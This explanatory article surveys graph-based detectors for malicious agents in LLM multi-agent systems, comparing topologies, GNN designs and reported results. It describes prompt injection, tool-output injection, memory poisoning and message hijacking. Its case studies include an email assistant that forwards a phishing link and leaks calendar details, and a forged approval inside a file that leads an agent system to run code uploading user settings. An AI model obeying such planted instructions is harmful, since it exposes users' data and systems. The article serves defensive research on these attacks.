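# Detecting malicious messages in multi-agent systems from who talks to whom

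## How agents are connected and how an attack spreads between them

A multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents that exchange messages to produce one result. One agent may draft a plan while another carries it out, or several may answer the same question and argue until they agree. Each agent consists of a language model, a role set by its instructions, a memory of earlier exchanges and, often, tools such as a web search or a document reader. Exchanging messages lets agents correct one another's errors, but it also lets false statements spread, so an attacker who controls a single agent can influence others without direct access to them. Researchers have built detectors that look for the malicious agent using both the text of the messages and the pattern of who sends to whom. This approach assumes that the pattern affects how an attack spreads. The evidence mostly supports that,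 though less uniformly than the papers' summaries suggest.

### Agents, links and rounds

A multi-agent system is usually described as a directed graph, called the communication graph or topology. Each agent is a node, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the second reads what the first writes. Direction matters because a reviewer may read a programmer's messages while the programmer never sees the reviewer's. A computer stores the graph as a square table with one row and one column per agent, with a 1 where a link exists and a 0 where none does.

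The conversation runs in rounds. At the start each agent sees only the user's query and writes a first answer. In every later round it reads the latest messages from its senders and answers again. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, a defence that checks messages before delivery, write the rule as

$$R_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{LLM}_i\left(Q, \{R_j^{(t-1)} : j \text{ sends to } i\}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the query and $R_i^{(t)}$ is the answer of agent $i$ in round $t$. Other systems run the agents one after another within a round, so that an agent waits for all its senders and then reads their answers from that same round. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, a detector that learns from labelled attacks, describe this version. The choice affects speed: under the formula above a false claim moves one link per round, whereas with agents running in sequence it can travel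 the whole length of a chain in a single round.

After the last round, the system must reduce the agents' answers to one. It may take a majority vote, ask one agent to summarise, or use the output of the agent that spoke last. An attacker must persuade enough agents to outvote the rest if the system takes a vote, but only the last speaker if the system uses that agent's output.

Most experiments use a few standard shapes. In a chain, each agent is linked only to the next. A tree branches out from one root agent, and each agent passes messages to those below it. In a star, a hub exchanges messages with all the other agents, which have no links to each other. For a random graph, the experimenter chooses what share of the possible links to include and picks them at random. In a complete graph, every agent reads messages from every other agent. With six agents, a chain and a star both have five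 links, and a complete graph has fifteen. Although the chain and the star have the same number of links, a message needs five steps to get from one end of the chain to the other and at most two to get between any two agents in the star.

### Four kinds of attack

Suppose a group of agents is planning a school picnic. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants hostile instructions in the text that an agent reads, such as "recommend Tuesday whatever the forecast." A *tool attack* arrives through an external tool. For example, an agent looks up the weather, and the page it gets back contains an instruction to praise a certain brand of lemonade. *Memory poisoning* puts a false record in an agent's notes, such as an entry that the park closes at noon, which the agent then repeats as fact.

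*Communication hijacking* alters a message in transit between two agents without compromising either one. For example, one agent writes that the bus leaves at nine, but the next agent reads that it leaves at ten. A detector that can only flag agents, and not the links between them, will tend to wrongly flag the sender.

A malicious agent is one that the attacker controls or has corrupted from the start. An infected agent is one that was sound at first but now repeats harmful content from others. In practice, the two become hard to tell apart, because after a few rounds they may write much the same thing.

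### The terms behind the scores

Detectors first turn each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, because they cannot compute with sentences. Two messages that recommend Tuesday in different words get similar lists, and a message about lemonade gets a very different one.

A *graph neural network* (GNN) takes one such list per agent and the links between agents as input. Each layer replaces an agent's numbers with a mixture of its own and its neighbours', a step called neighbour aggregation. After one layer, an agent's numbers reflect the agents directly linked to it, and after two layers they also reflect agents two links away. Shi and colleagues use a layer to roughly represent a round of communication between agents. The network learns from examples how to weight the mixture, and a final step turns each agent's numbers into a suspicion score.

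The *AUC* measures how well those scores rank the agents. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious agent scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. With two malicious and four sound agents there are eight such pairs, so a detector that orders seven of them correctly has an AUC of 87.5%. Random guessing gives 50%. An operator still has to choose the score above which to raise an alarm, and a high AUC does not determine how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

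Wang and colleagues define the *attack success rate* (ASR) as the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer incorrectly, so it also counts honest mistakes. Agents running GPT-4o-mini in a chain start at 29.06% on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, before anything has spread. The rise from that starting point is therefore a better measure of spread than the ASR itself. Even the rise mixes two effects, because agents that talk can spread the attack but also correct each other. With GPT-4o in a chain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ASR under attack and without any defence fell from 14.16% to 10.83% over three rounds.

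### How much the shape matters

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the shapes. They connected six copies of GPT-4o-mini and told one of them to give a wrong answer and defend it with plausible reasons. The agents answered ten times, the first time without hearing each other, and the score was the accuracy of the other five agents. When the agents judged whether 153 factual statements were true or false, accuracy began between 93% and 95% in every shape. By the tenth turn it had fallen to 84.18% in the chain, 80.39% in the complete graph, 78.17% in the cycle (a chain with its ends joined), 75.03% in the tree and 66.80% in the star.

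Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected systems are more vulnerable, but their results fit the attacker's position better than the number of links. The complete graph has the most links, yet it had the second-best accuracy on the factual statements. The study reports the attacker's eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for a node with well-connected neighbours. The values match an attacker at the end of the chain, at the root of the tree and at the hub of the star. On both the factual statements and CSQA, final accuracy falls as this score rises, with the cycle and the complete graph tied on centrality. Yu and colleagues count the negative correlation against the measure, but it is what one would expect if a better-placed attacker does more damage.

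The star in *NetSafe* also seems to have a ring of links joining its outer agents, in addition to their links to the hub. Its reported network efficiency, a measure of how short the paths between agents are, fits that layout. An outer agent would then receive messages from three others, one of them the attacker, while an agent in the complete graph receives messages from five, also including one attacker. The attacker's smaller share of the messages may be why the complete graph held up better.

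Some content hardly spreads, whatever the shape of the network. On mathematics problems, all five shapes scored within three points of each other, and the complete graph did best. When the attacker argued for social stereotypes, the sound agents still identified them as bias at least 99.6% of the time. In a complete graph of five attackers and one sound agent, built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a moderation tool gave the attackers' harmful text an average toxicity score of 0.920, compared with 0.097 for the sound agent's text. Safety training seems to have protected agents from crude content but not from plausible falsehoods.

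Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to separating the number of links from the attacker's seat. They used six GPT-3.5 agents on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly. Starting from a full graph, they removed links at random until only a chain remained. For each graph they forced one agent to give a wrong answer and recorded whether the group's final answer flipped. They then averaged over the agents:

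$$\mathrm{TCTE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i}} \cdot \mathrm{flip}_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $d_i$ is the number of links agent $i$ has, and $\mathrm{flip}_i$ is 1 if corrupting that agent changed whether the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. The effect was largest in the full graph and up to 19% smaller in the chain. Since the formula gives less weight to well-connected agents, the raw difference in flips was, if anything, larger.

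Shen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, taking 500 questions that the group had got wrong and giving one agent the correct answer. This time the full graph had the advantage, with an effect 10.5% higher, because corrections travel along the same links as errors. Removing links to stop lies will therefore also stop some corrections. Accuracy on the task was best at moderate density.

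Wang and colleagues add more models and more kinds of attack. The undefended runs on CSQA, in which certain agents had the task of spreading misinformation, give this picture (ASR in per cent, before the spread and after three rounds):

| Model | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.06 → 45.93 | 29.06 → 45.31 | 29.06 → 48.75 | 28.75 → 54.23 |
| GPT-4o | 22.00 → 34.17 | 18.66 → 34.00 | 28.57 → 40.95 | 20.00 → 44.06 |
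| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.40 → 52.22 | 33.91 → 56.33 | 31.93 → 55.64 | 26.24 → 53.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.25 → 50.00 | 28.70 → 42.95 | 25.97 → 56.87 | 26.62 → 41.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.75 → 55.21 | 24.68 → 63.43 | 24.68 → 74.37 | 23.75 → 76.25 |

The attack spread in all four shapes for every model, but the ranking of the shapes depended on the model. Shape mattered most for DeepSeek-V3, with a rise of about 50 points in the star and 31 in the chain. For Llama, the rises in all four shapes were within five points of one another. The random graph was nearly the safest shape for Claude 3.5 Haiku but the worst for the other four models.

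The effect of the graph's shape also depended on the attack. Under tool attacks, GPT-4o-mini's ASR rose from 3.07% to 36.54% in a chain but only from 3.33% to 26.16% in a random graph, the reverse of the order on CSQA. On GSM8K, ASR rose by no more than seven points for any combination of model and shape. In further runs with 20 to 80 agents, ASR did not rise or fall steadily with group size. After three rounds it was 25.93% with 20 agents, 50.77% with 65 and 22.81% with 80.

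### Measurements with newer models

All these models date from 2024 or earlier; Yu and colleagues released the first version of *NetSafe* in October 2024. A different team, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), studied the same question with ten models in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They instructed some agents to promote 540 invented claims, and in each round asked the honest agents whether they accepted, rejected or doubted the claim. The models accepted the claims readily, and in the worst case 96.0% of the honest agents ended up convinced. Acceptance barely declined after the promoters withdrew, so removing the source of a false claim does not by itself stop agents from believing it.

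The shape of the network seems to have mattered less in that study than in the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues compared a complete graph, a binary tree and a network of two communities, and found that the links affected how fast a claim spread. They attribute differences in its final reach to the claim's plausibility and subject and to the size and make-up of the network. This is probably partly because the agents could also search a shared simulated web, where the promoters and any convinced agents published articles. A claim could therefore reach an agent that had no path to its source in the communication graph. Many deployed agents also have web access, so the result is not just an artefact of the study's design, and a detector that sees only the links between agents cannot observe this route.

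*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) let agents running a recent model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, form their own network and then tracked false content through it for five rounds. Position still mattered: errors that began with central agents spread faster and further, while those from the periphery often stayed contained. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports the strongest spread in networks with a few large hubs, ahead of complete graphs, and the weakest in rings. Both results agree with the reading of *NetSafe* in which the attacker's position matters more than the total number of links.

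The safest arrangement of agents can differ from task to task. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, studied a malicious user who asks the whole system for something harmful, rather than one agent infecting the next. With GPT-4o on browser tasks, the star completed 31% of the harmful requests, the chain 16% and the mesh, in which agents talk peer to peer, 7%. On code generation, the chain completed the most at 42.5% and the star the fewest of the three at 17.5%. Hagag and colleagues attribute the browser result to the hub splitting a request into small steps that look innocent to the agents carrying them out. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser requests in any arrangement, so a better-trained model removed most of the difference between arrangements on that task.

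Shi and colleagues give a further reason to look beyond single agents. They ran a six-agent system once normally and once with a tool attack on one agent, then compared the agents' numerical states in the two runs. No single agent deviated by more than 3.00%, but the combined state deviated by 51.78%. The size of that gap depends on how the states are combined. Under a plain sum or average, it could arise only if the agents' normal states largely cancelled out, which would make the total small and even a small change to it large in percentage terms. The pilot shows how an attack might escape a check on each agent separately, but it is weak evidence of how much harm builds up along the links.

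## Turning a conversation between agents into a graph a detector can read

A detector needs the whole conversation in numerical form to judge agents together rather than one at a time. Most designs log each message with its sender, receiver and round, then turn the text into an embedding. They attach the embeddings to the nodes or links of the communication graph, and a graph neural network combines each agent's numbers with its neighbours'. The designs differ mainly in what gets its own embedding, and this choice limits what the detector can flag: an agent, a link, a round or a phrase.

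### From a log to numbers

The simplest version gives each agent one embedding, made from its response. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a detector trained only on normal conversations, makes these embeddings with SentenceBERT, a small language model. SentenceBERT stays frozen while the detector trains, so training takes little compute, but the detector cannot recover a difference that the embeddings do not capture. For example, "The bus leaves at nine" and "the bus leaves at ten" will probably get very similar embeddings, although confusing them could make someone miss the bus.

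An agent's latest response also reveals nothing about whether it has changed its mind. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuild the graph after every round and compute each agent's embedding from its current and earlier responses together:

$$h_i^{(t)} = \mathcal{T}\left(R_i^{(t)}, R_i^{(1)}, \dots, R_i^{(t-1)}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the text encoder and $R_i^{(t)}$ is the response of agent $i$ in round $t$. They give each link an embedding too, which summarises everything sent along it so far:

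$$e_{ij}^{(t)} = \mathcal{F}\left(\mathcal{T}(R_{i \to j}^{(1)}), \dots, \mathcal{T}(R_{i \to j}^{(K)})\right)$$

$K$ is the number of times agent $i$ has written to agent $j$. It can be smaller than the number of rounds because some systems open and close links during a run. $\mathcal{F}$ is a learned function that ignores the order of its inputs, so two honest messages followed by a hostile one produce the same link embedding as the same three messages in reverse.

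If an agent sends the same text to everyone, as in most of the experiments so far, the link embeddings add little because they repeat what the agent's node already holds. They become useful when an agent sends different messages to different receivers. They could also expose a message altered in transit, provided the log records both what the sender wrote and what the receiver got.

Then comes neighbour aggregation. In each layer $l$, Wang and colleagues update an agent's numbers as follows:

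$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{COMB}\left(h_i^{(l-1)}, \mathrm{AGGR}\{\psi(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ji}) : j \text{ sends to } i\}\right)$$

The function $\psi$ merges a sender's numbers with those of the link it used, AGGR pools the results from all agents that sent messages to a given agent into one list, and COMB merges that list with the receiving agent's own numbers. Because AGGR includes only senders, an agent's numbers after a single layer reflect what it wrote and the messages it received, but not whom it wrote to. After the last layer, a scoring function turns each agent's list into a probability that an attacker has compromised that agent.

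*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) is a detector that follows a conversation over time. It uses two layers, so the numbers for the agent at the end of a six-agent chain reflect only two of the other five agents. Shi and colleagues use their layers to estimate, without running the language models, how far a message would spread.

### A five-agent example

An invented example shows what the links can contribute. Five agents are preparing a school picnic. Agents 1, 2 and 5 are assigned to discuss the food, and agents 3 and 4 the bus. Links run both ways between 1 and 2, 1 and 5, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4. Each embedding has two numbers, the first for food and the second for transport. Agents 1 and 2 write about food and get (1, 0), while agents 3 and 4 write about the bus and get (0, 1). An attacker controls agent 5 and makes it flood the food group with bus timetables, so it also gets (0, 1).

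One way to find the odd one out is to compare each agent with the average of all five, which is (0.4, 0.6). Cosine similarity, a common measure for this, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For an agent that writes about the bus it is

$$\frac{0 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.6^2}} \approx 0.83$$

and for an agent that writes about food it is about 0.55. Another way is to compare each agent only with the average of its neighbours.

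| Agent | Embedding | Neighbours | Similarity to all five | Similarity to neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2, 5 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1, 5 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 4 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | 1, 2 | 0.83 | 0 |

Agents 1 and 2 look suspicious when compared with the whole group, because the other three agents write about the bus. Comparing each agent with its neighbours picks out agent 5 instead. Agents 3 and 5 have identical embeddings, so no filter that uses only these embeddings could tell them apart.

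Agent 5 would have the same embedding, links and score of 0 if it were an honest transport specialist whose job is to tell the food group how many cool boxes fit on the bus. The comparison measures disagreement with neighbours, and agents with different jobs disagree for good reasons. Adding the agent's role to its node might help, but both Wang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues build the node embedding from responses alone, so it reflects the role only as far as the text reveals it. The scores would also be the same if agents 1 and 2 were the attackers and agent 5 were the only sound agent in its group.

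The graph also depends on when it is built. If agents 1 and 2 come to believe agent 5 and start writing about the bus, all five embeddings become (0, 1), every similarity rises to 1, and the graph no longer distinguishes the attacker. This is a good reason to check after every round and to keep earlier responses, which would still show that agents 1 and 2 once wrote about food and agent 5 did not.

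### Over-smoothing

The comparison worked because it kept agent 5's own embedding separate from the average of its neighbours' embeddings. Many graph networks instead include an agent's own embedding in that average. Agents 1, 2 and 5 are all linked to each other, so each would average the same three embeddings and get (0.67, 0.33). After one layer, the attacker would be indistinguishable from the agents it is trying to mislead.

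This effect, in which repeated averaging makes a node resemble its neighbours, is called over-smoothing. In a sparser graph it would take more layers, but nodes would still become more alike. This is especially harmful here because the detector is looking for the node that differs. The graph convolution in *GUARDIAN* has no separate term for an agent's own embedding. The COMB step of Wang and colleagues has one, but it merges the agent's embedding with its neighbours' at every layer, so the network has to learn not to dilute it.

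Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, which introduces a detector called XG-Guard, add the original embedding back after the graph step:

$$h_i = \mathrm{GNN}(x_i, A) + x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's own embedding and $A$ is the table of links. If the GNN were a plain average, agent 5 would now have (0.67, 1.33) and agents 1 and 2 would have (1.67, 0.33), so the difference returns.

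Miao and colleagues join three lists end to end for each agent: its own embedding, a weighted average of its neighbours' embeddings, and the average embedding of the whole system. If the neighbour average is unweighted, agent 5 gets (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and agent 3 gets (0, 1), (0, 1), (0.4, 0.6). They differ only in the middle pair, which comes from the links. The last pair is the same for every agent in the conversation and serves as a reference point. Detection of a memory-poisoning attack got worse when Miao and colleagues removed either the neighbour part or the whole-system part, and was worst when they removed both.

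Keeping an agent's own embedding can let the detector do well while hardly using the links. Results from Pan and colleagues suggest that this may happen. They tested a version of XG-Guard that had only the sentence embeddings and the graph step. Its AUC on tool attacks was 90.67% in the chain, the tree, the star and the random graph, and its AUC on prompt injection with GSM8K was 87.56% in all four. On the other four attacks, the AUC differed by less than half a point between shapes. This would be surprising if the links had much influence on the scores. The full system's AUC varied more, by up to about five points between shapes.

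### Pointing to a link, a phrase or a round

Wang and colleagues feed link embeddings into their network, but it outputs one probability per agent, so the detector cannot identify a message altered in transit.

Zhou and colleagues treat attacks on agents and attacks on messages in transit as separate problems. Their network compresses the graph, then rebuilds the text embeddings and the links, and treats any poorly rebuilt part as suspicious. In principle this scores every node and link, but the system then removes the agent with the highest score. Rebuilding the links also helps little against the attacks described so far. An attacker who sends false statements over its usual links doesn't change the pattern of links, so any evidence has to come from the text.

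Pan and colleagues give each token (a word or piece of a word) its own embedding, because a hostile instruction may take up only a few words of an otherwise ordinary response, and a single embedding for the whole response can hide it. They then add the sentence embedding to each token's embedding. Because responses differ in length, they average the token embeddings in each response before the graph step, then add the step's output back to every token. All tokens in a response therefore receive the same contribution from the links. The links can make the whole response look more or less suspicious, but only the text distinguishes one phrase from another within it.

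In the case studies, XG-Guard gave high scores to phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". It also highlighted some punctuation marks, because the text encoder stores part of the surrounding meaning in them. Pan and colleagues do not measure how often the highlighted phrase caused the harm, so an operator can use the highlights to decide where to start reading, but not as proof.

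Token embeddings help to find the agent. In the tree, removing them lowered AUC from 99.56% to 90.67% on tool attacks and from 89.78% to 80.44% on prompt injection with CSQA. But how the token and sentence scores are combined also matters. When Pan and colleagues simply averaged them, AUC on tool attacks in the tree dropped to 48.27%, slightly worse than guessing.

Other designs give each agent a separate node for each round. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *PropGuard*, a system for tracing an attack to its source, because they argue that a single node per agent merges text from many rounds and hides how the harm spread. Zhou and colleagues also use one node per agent per round, so six agents talking for three rounds become eighteen nodes. One kind of link connects an agent to itself in the next round, and another connects a sender to a receiver that used its message in the next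 round. In the picnic example, such a graph would show agent 5 writing about the bus in round one and agents 1 and 2 joining it in round two.

Yan and colleagues keep two versions of this graph. In the first, the nodes hold only the agents' responses, which a small GNN uses to make a first estimate of risk with little compute. In the second, the nodes also hold the messages each agent received, the contents of its memory and what its tools returned. A trained language-model inspector explores the second graph outwards from the riskiest nodes. A further step identifies which of the nodes it collected are harmful and whether the harm came in through a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself. A harmful node with no harmful node before it counts as a source. These findings are far more informative than a suspicion score for an agent, but producing them requires access to every agent's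 memory and tool output. A company has that access if it runs all the agents itself, but usually not if its agents talk to another company's.

### SentinelAgent: tools in the graph and a language model as overseer

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents tools as nodes alongside agents. A link can be a message between two agents or a call from an agent to a tool, and it carries a timestamp, the content and any arguments passed to the tool. An agent's node holds its instructions, role and declared abilities, and a tool's node holds its expected inputs and outputs. Shared memory can also be a node. The graph therefore includes some routes that a graph of agents alone leaves out, such as the shared web through which false claims spread in the study of false beliefs described earlier.

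Before the system starts, He et al. build a static graph of every interaction the design allows. While the system runs, they build a second graph of the interactions that actually take place. Comparing the two can reveal, for example, that an agent has called a tool it had no permission to use.

The checks cover nodes, links and paths. A node check tests whether an agent keeps to its role or a tool behaves as specified. A link check tests whether a message contains hostile instructions or changes a task without authority. A path check looks for individually harmless steps that together cause harm, such as when an injected instruction passes through a coordinating agent and causes unsafe code to run.

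Unlike the detectors above, SentinelAgent does not use a graph neural network for these checks. It consists of three modules that run alongside the agents:

- The event monitor collects events through hooks in the running system and turns them into nodes and links.
- The behaviour analyser applies fixed rules for permissions and uses language models to judge content. Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, checks nodes for jailbreaks and invented tool calls, and LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail, checks links for prompt injection. The analyser then compares the path so far with a library of known attack paths. If a path matches, it repeats the node and link checks with a stricter threshold, and if these still find nothing, it passes the case to a human.
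- The risk responder ranks the alerts, traces the problem back to where it entered and recommends a repair.

The library of attack paths comes partly from a language model, which reads the system's configuration and lists normal and abnormal behaviour for each role. Security experts then correct the list and add their own policies. He and colleagues considered treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as an attack, but decided this would cause too many false alarms. Unusual paths are easy to spot when agents always act in a fixed order, but harder to spot when a coordinator chooses the next agent according to the task, because honest paths then vary from run to run.

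The first of two case studies is an email assistant. One agent classifies incoming mail, another summarises important messages for the user, and a third answers unimportant ones, checking the user's calendar if necessary. In one attack, an email posing as a notice from the personnel department asked the assistant to forward it to someone else, along with its link to a malicious website. The assistant did so. In the other, a stranger wrote that there was no rush and asked what the user was doing right now. The assistant looked in the calendar and replied that the user was busy with his wife's dinner.

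He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected both attacks. They cite a deviation in the path as one of the signs, because the classifier had passed the email to the answering agent instead of the summariser. But unimportant mail normally takes that route too, and they acknowledge that the attacks share a path with harmless traffic. The evidence had to come from the content, such as an unauthorised address or too much detail from the calendar. In the second attack, the answering agent was following its instructions to check the calendar and explain if the user was busy, so its reply was a violation only under a policy on how much it may reveal.

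The second case study is Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft in which a coordinator directs agents that read files, browse the web, and write and run code. The user asked it to open a text file. The file contained a claim that the only way to see its contents was to run it as a program, along with a forged conversation in which the code-running agent warned of a security risk and the user approved anyway. The coordinator ordered that the file be run, and the program uploaded a settings file from the user's computer to a remote server. According to He and colleagues, SentinelAgent traced the whole chain of events, from the ambiguous request to the unsafe code.

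A detector that rebuilt the graph from a printed transcript might mistake the forged approval for a real message from the user and add it to the graph. Logging with hooks in the running system should avoid this, because the hooks record the entire file, including the forged conversation, as the output of one tool.

He and colleagues report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or measurement of the added delay or cost. For the email assistant, they generated the normal and attack runs themselves. The two case studies show that the method can explain an attack in detail, but not how often it would miss one or interrupt legitimate work. He and colleagues also assume that no attacker compromises SentinelAgent itself, though they concede that hostile inputs may also mislead its language models, which have to read the attacker's text to judge it.

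## Classifiers trained on labelled attacks

The most direct way to train a detector on these graphs is to give it conversations in which the malicious agents are labelled. Real attacks rarely come with such labels, but researchers who stage an attack know which agents they corrupted. G-Safeguard, which Wang and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2025, learns from staged attacks. It works well against attacks like those in its training data, often even when the language model or the size of the group changes, but much worse against different kinds of attack.

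### From messages to a probability

After every round, G-Safeguard runs the GNN described in the previous section on the updated graph. The GNN outputs a list of numbers for each agent $i$, written $h_i^{(t,L)}$, where $t$ is the round and $L$ is the last layer. The GNN applies the same learned functions to every agent, so an operator can run it on a group of any size without retraining.

A learned function $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ then reduces each agent's list to a single score, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the score into a probability:

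$$p\left(i \in \mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{atk}}^{(t)} \mid h_i^{(t,L)}\right) = \sigma\left(f_\theta(h_i^{(t,L)})\right)$$

$\mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{atk}}^{(t)}$ is the set of attacked agents in round $t$. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%.

Training minimises the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{i,t}\left[y_i \log p_i^{(t)} + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-p_i^{(t)}\right)\right]$$

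The label $y_i$ is 1 for an attacked agent and 0 for a sound one, $p_i^{(t)}$ is the probability above, and $\mathbb{E}_{i,t}$ is the average over agents and rounds. For each agent, the label sets one of the two terms to zero. If the network gives an attacked agent a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, but at 0.1 it is about 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss most.

The label in this formula has no round index, so a sound agent that starts repeating a falsehood in round two seems to keep its label of 0. Yet Wang and colleagues describe the set of attacked agents as growing from round to round. Taken literally, the loss trains the network to find the original attackers and to treat infected agents as sound, however closely their messages come to resemble the attackers' messages.

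### Staging the attacks

To produce training data, Wang and colleagues generated graphs with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the possible links. For the prompt attacks, they combined these graphs with questions from CSQA, MMLU and GSM8K and drew 800 of the combinations at random. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents then held the conversations, with some agents assigned to mislead the others.

The attackers' instructions depended on the task. On CSQA and MMLU, the attacker was told that a given answer was certainly right and that it should persuade the other agents with reasons. On GSM8K, it had to contradict the others even when they were correct. In the tool attack, it had to find an instruction hidden in a tool's output and pass it on. These cases came from InjecAgent, a collection of hostile tool outputs. Wang and colleagues kept only those that had failed to fool GPT-4o-mini, so if a GPT-4o-mini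 agent later obeyed the instruction, another agent had probably persuaded it. In the memory attack, the attacker's context contained false passages from PoisonRAG, a memory-poisoning benchmark, and it had to convince the others of the answer it drew from those passages.

This set-up may make attackers easier to recognise than they would be in practice. The sound agents' instructions are to collaborate or work out the answer together, while most of the attackers' instructions are to persuade or contradict. The two groups may therefore write in different tones, whether or not what they write is true. The test attackers appear to have had the same instructions as the training attackers, so a classifier that had learned only the tone could still score well.

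### Results on familiar attacks

Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on the same five models and four shapes as in the table of undefended runs shown earlier. Whenever it flagged an agent, the system cut that agent's outgoing links for the next round. Averaging the ASR over the 20 combinations of model and shape gives the following picture (in per cent):

| Attack | Before any exchange | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
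| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 26.5 | 51.3 | 29.9 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 15.6 | 37.4 | 15.4 |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 9.9 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 16.6 | 37.7 | 25.0 |
| Memory poisoning, PoisonRAG | 9.9 | 31.9 | 16.9 |

The defence removed nearly all of the spread on the two sets of multiple-choice questions. One of the largest reductions was with DeepSeek-V3 in a random graph on CSQA, where the defence lowered the attack success rate after three rounds from 76.25% to 32.18%. On GSM8K there was little spread even without the defence.

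These averages come from the raw pairs of results because several of the differences printed beside them are wrong. For example, for GPT-4o-mini under memory poisoning in a chain, the ASR fell from 18.13% to 9.95%, a difference of 8.18 points, but the paper prints 33.58. This error seems to have carried over into the introduction, which gives the average reduction for memory poisoning as 16.27 points, while the raw pairs give 15.0. Two of the decreases on GSM8K are also marked with an upward arrow.

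Tool attacks are the exception to the good results, and there the outcome depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.54 → 2.96 | 47.50 → 4.16 | 40.18 → 3.57 | 26.16 → 3.33 |
| GPT-4o | 16.15 → 5.38 | 12.50 → 1.67 | 6.67 → 0.83 | 3.33 → 4.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.61 → 60.77 | 70.83 → 58.33 | 70.69 → 49.14 | 65.00 → 53.33 |
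| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.83 → 29.16 | 25.86 → 29.31 | 16.67 → 25.00 | 17.50 → 24.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.67 → 42.67 | 47.37 → 50.87 | 67.86 → 25.00 | 50.00 → 26.67 |

Each cell compares the ASR after three rounds without and with G-Safeguard. The defence almost eliminated the attack for GPT-4o-mini, the model that produced the training data, but raised the ASR for Claude 3.5 Haiku in all four shapes. In the chain, Claude's ASR levelled off at 20.83% after one round without the defence, but kept climbing with it, from 23.33% to 26.67% and then 29.16%. Wang and colleagues do not explain this. The classifier may have misjudged Claude's writing style and cut off sound agents whose replies would have discouraged the others from obeying. The DeepSeek-V3 result for the chain is also uncertain, because the appendix's round-by-round figures put the defended ASR at 50.88%, not 42.67%.

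The defended and undefended runs sometimes started at different ASRs, even though the classifier cannot have any effect before the first exchange. For Llama under tool attack in the chain, the ASR started at 50.00% without the defence and 43.07% with it. It then rose by 19.61 points without the defence and 17.70 with it, so most of the apparent benefit was there from the start. DeepSeek-V3 on MMLU in the chain has the same problem, with the two runs starting at 16.36% and 8.58%. Unequal starting levels do not account for the large gains on CSQA, where the runs mostly started within two points of each other.

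Wang and colleagues also measured how accurately the classifier recognised attackers. On PoisonRAG, its accuracy was sometimes higher with Llama and Claude than with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy was lower with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but most of those results were above 75%. In groups of agents with different roles, built with the role-playing framework CAMEL, accuracy was above 80% on CSQA and MMLU. If these figures also count sound agents, they are less impressive, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about every sound agent. Recognising attackers well did not guarantee protection. Under memory poisoning in a chain, the ASR of the Claude agents was 38.60% with the defence, compared with 50.88% without it.

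Miao and colleagues, who developed BlindGuard, tested G-Safeguard themselves and largely confirmed its strength on familiar attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, its AUC was between 93.78% and 100% across six attack-dataset combinations and four graph shapes. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, G-Safeguard cut the ASR of prompt injection on CSQA in a random graph from 75.3% to 21.0%. They also tested it on conversations without attacks, where wrongly cutting off a sound agent could lower accuracy. Accuracy on CSQA was 90.0% without a defence and between 88.3% and 91.7% with G-Safeguard. These scores would fit a test of about 60 questions, so each difference from 90.0% may be no more than one question.

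### Larger groups

Wang and colleagues trained a version of the classifier on groups of eight agents and applied it unchanged to groups of 20 to 80. The ASR after three rounds of prompt injection was:

| Agents | No defence | G-Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 25.93% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.66% | 3.04% |
| 50 | 23.00% | 3.50% |
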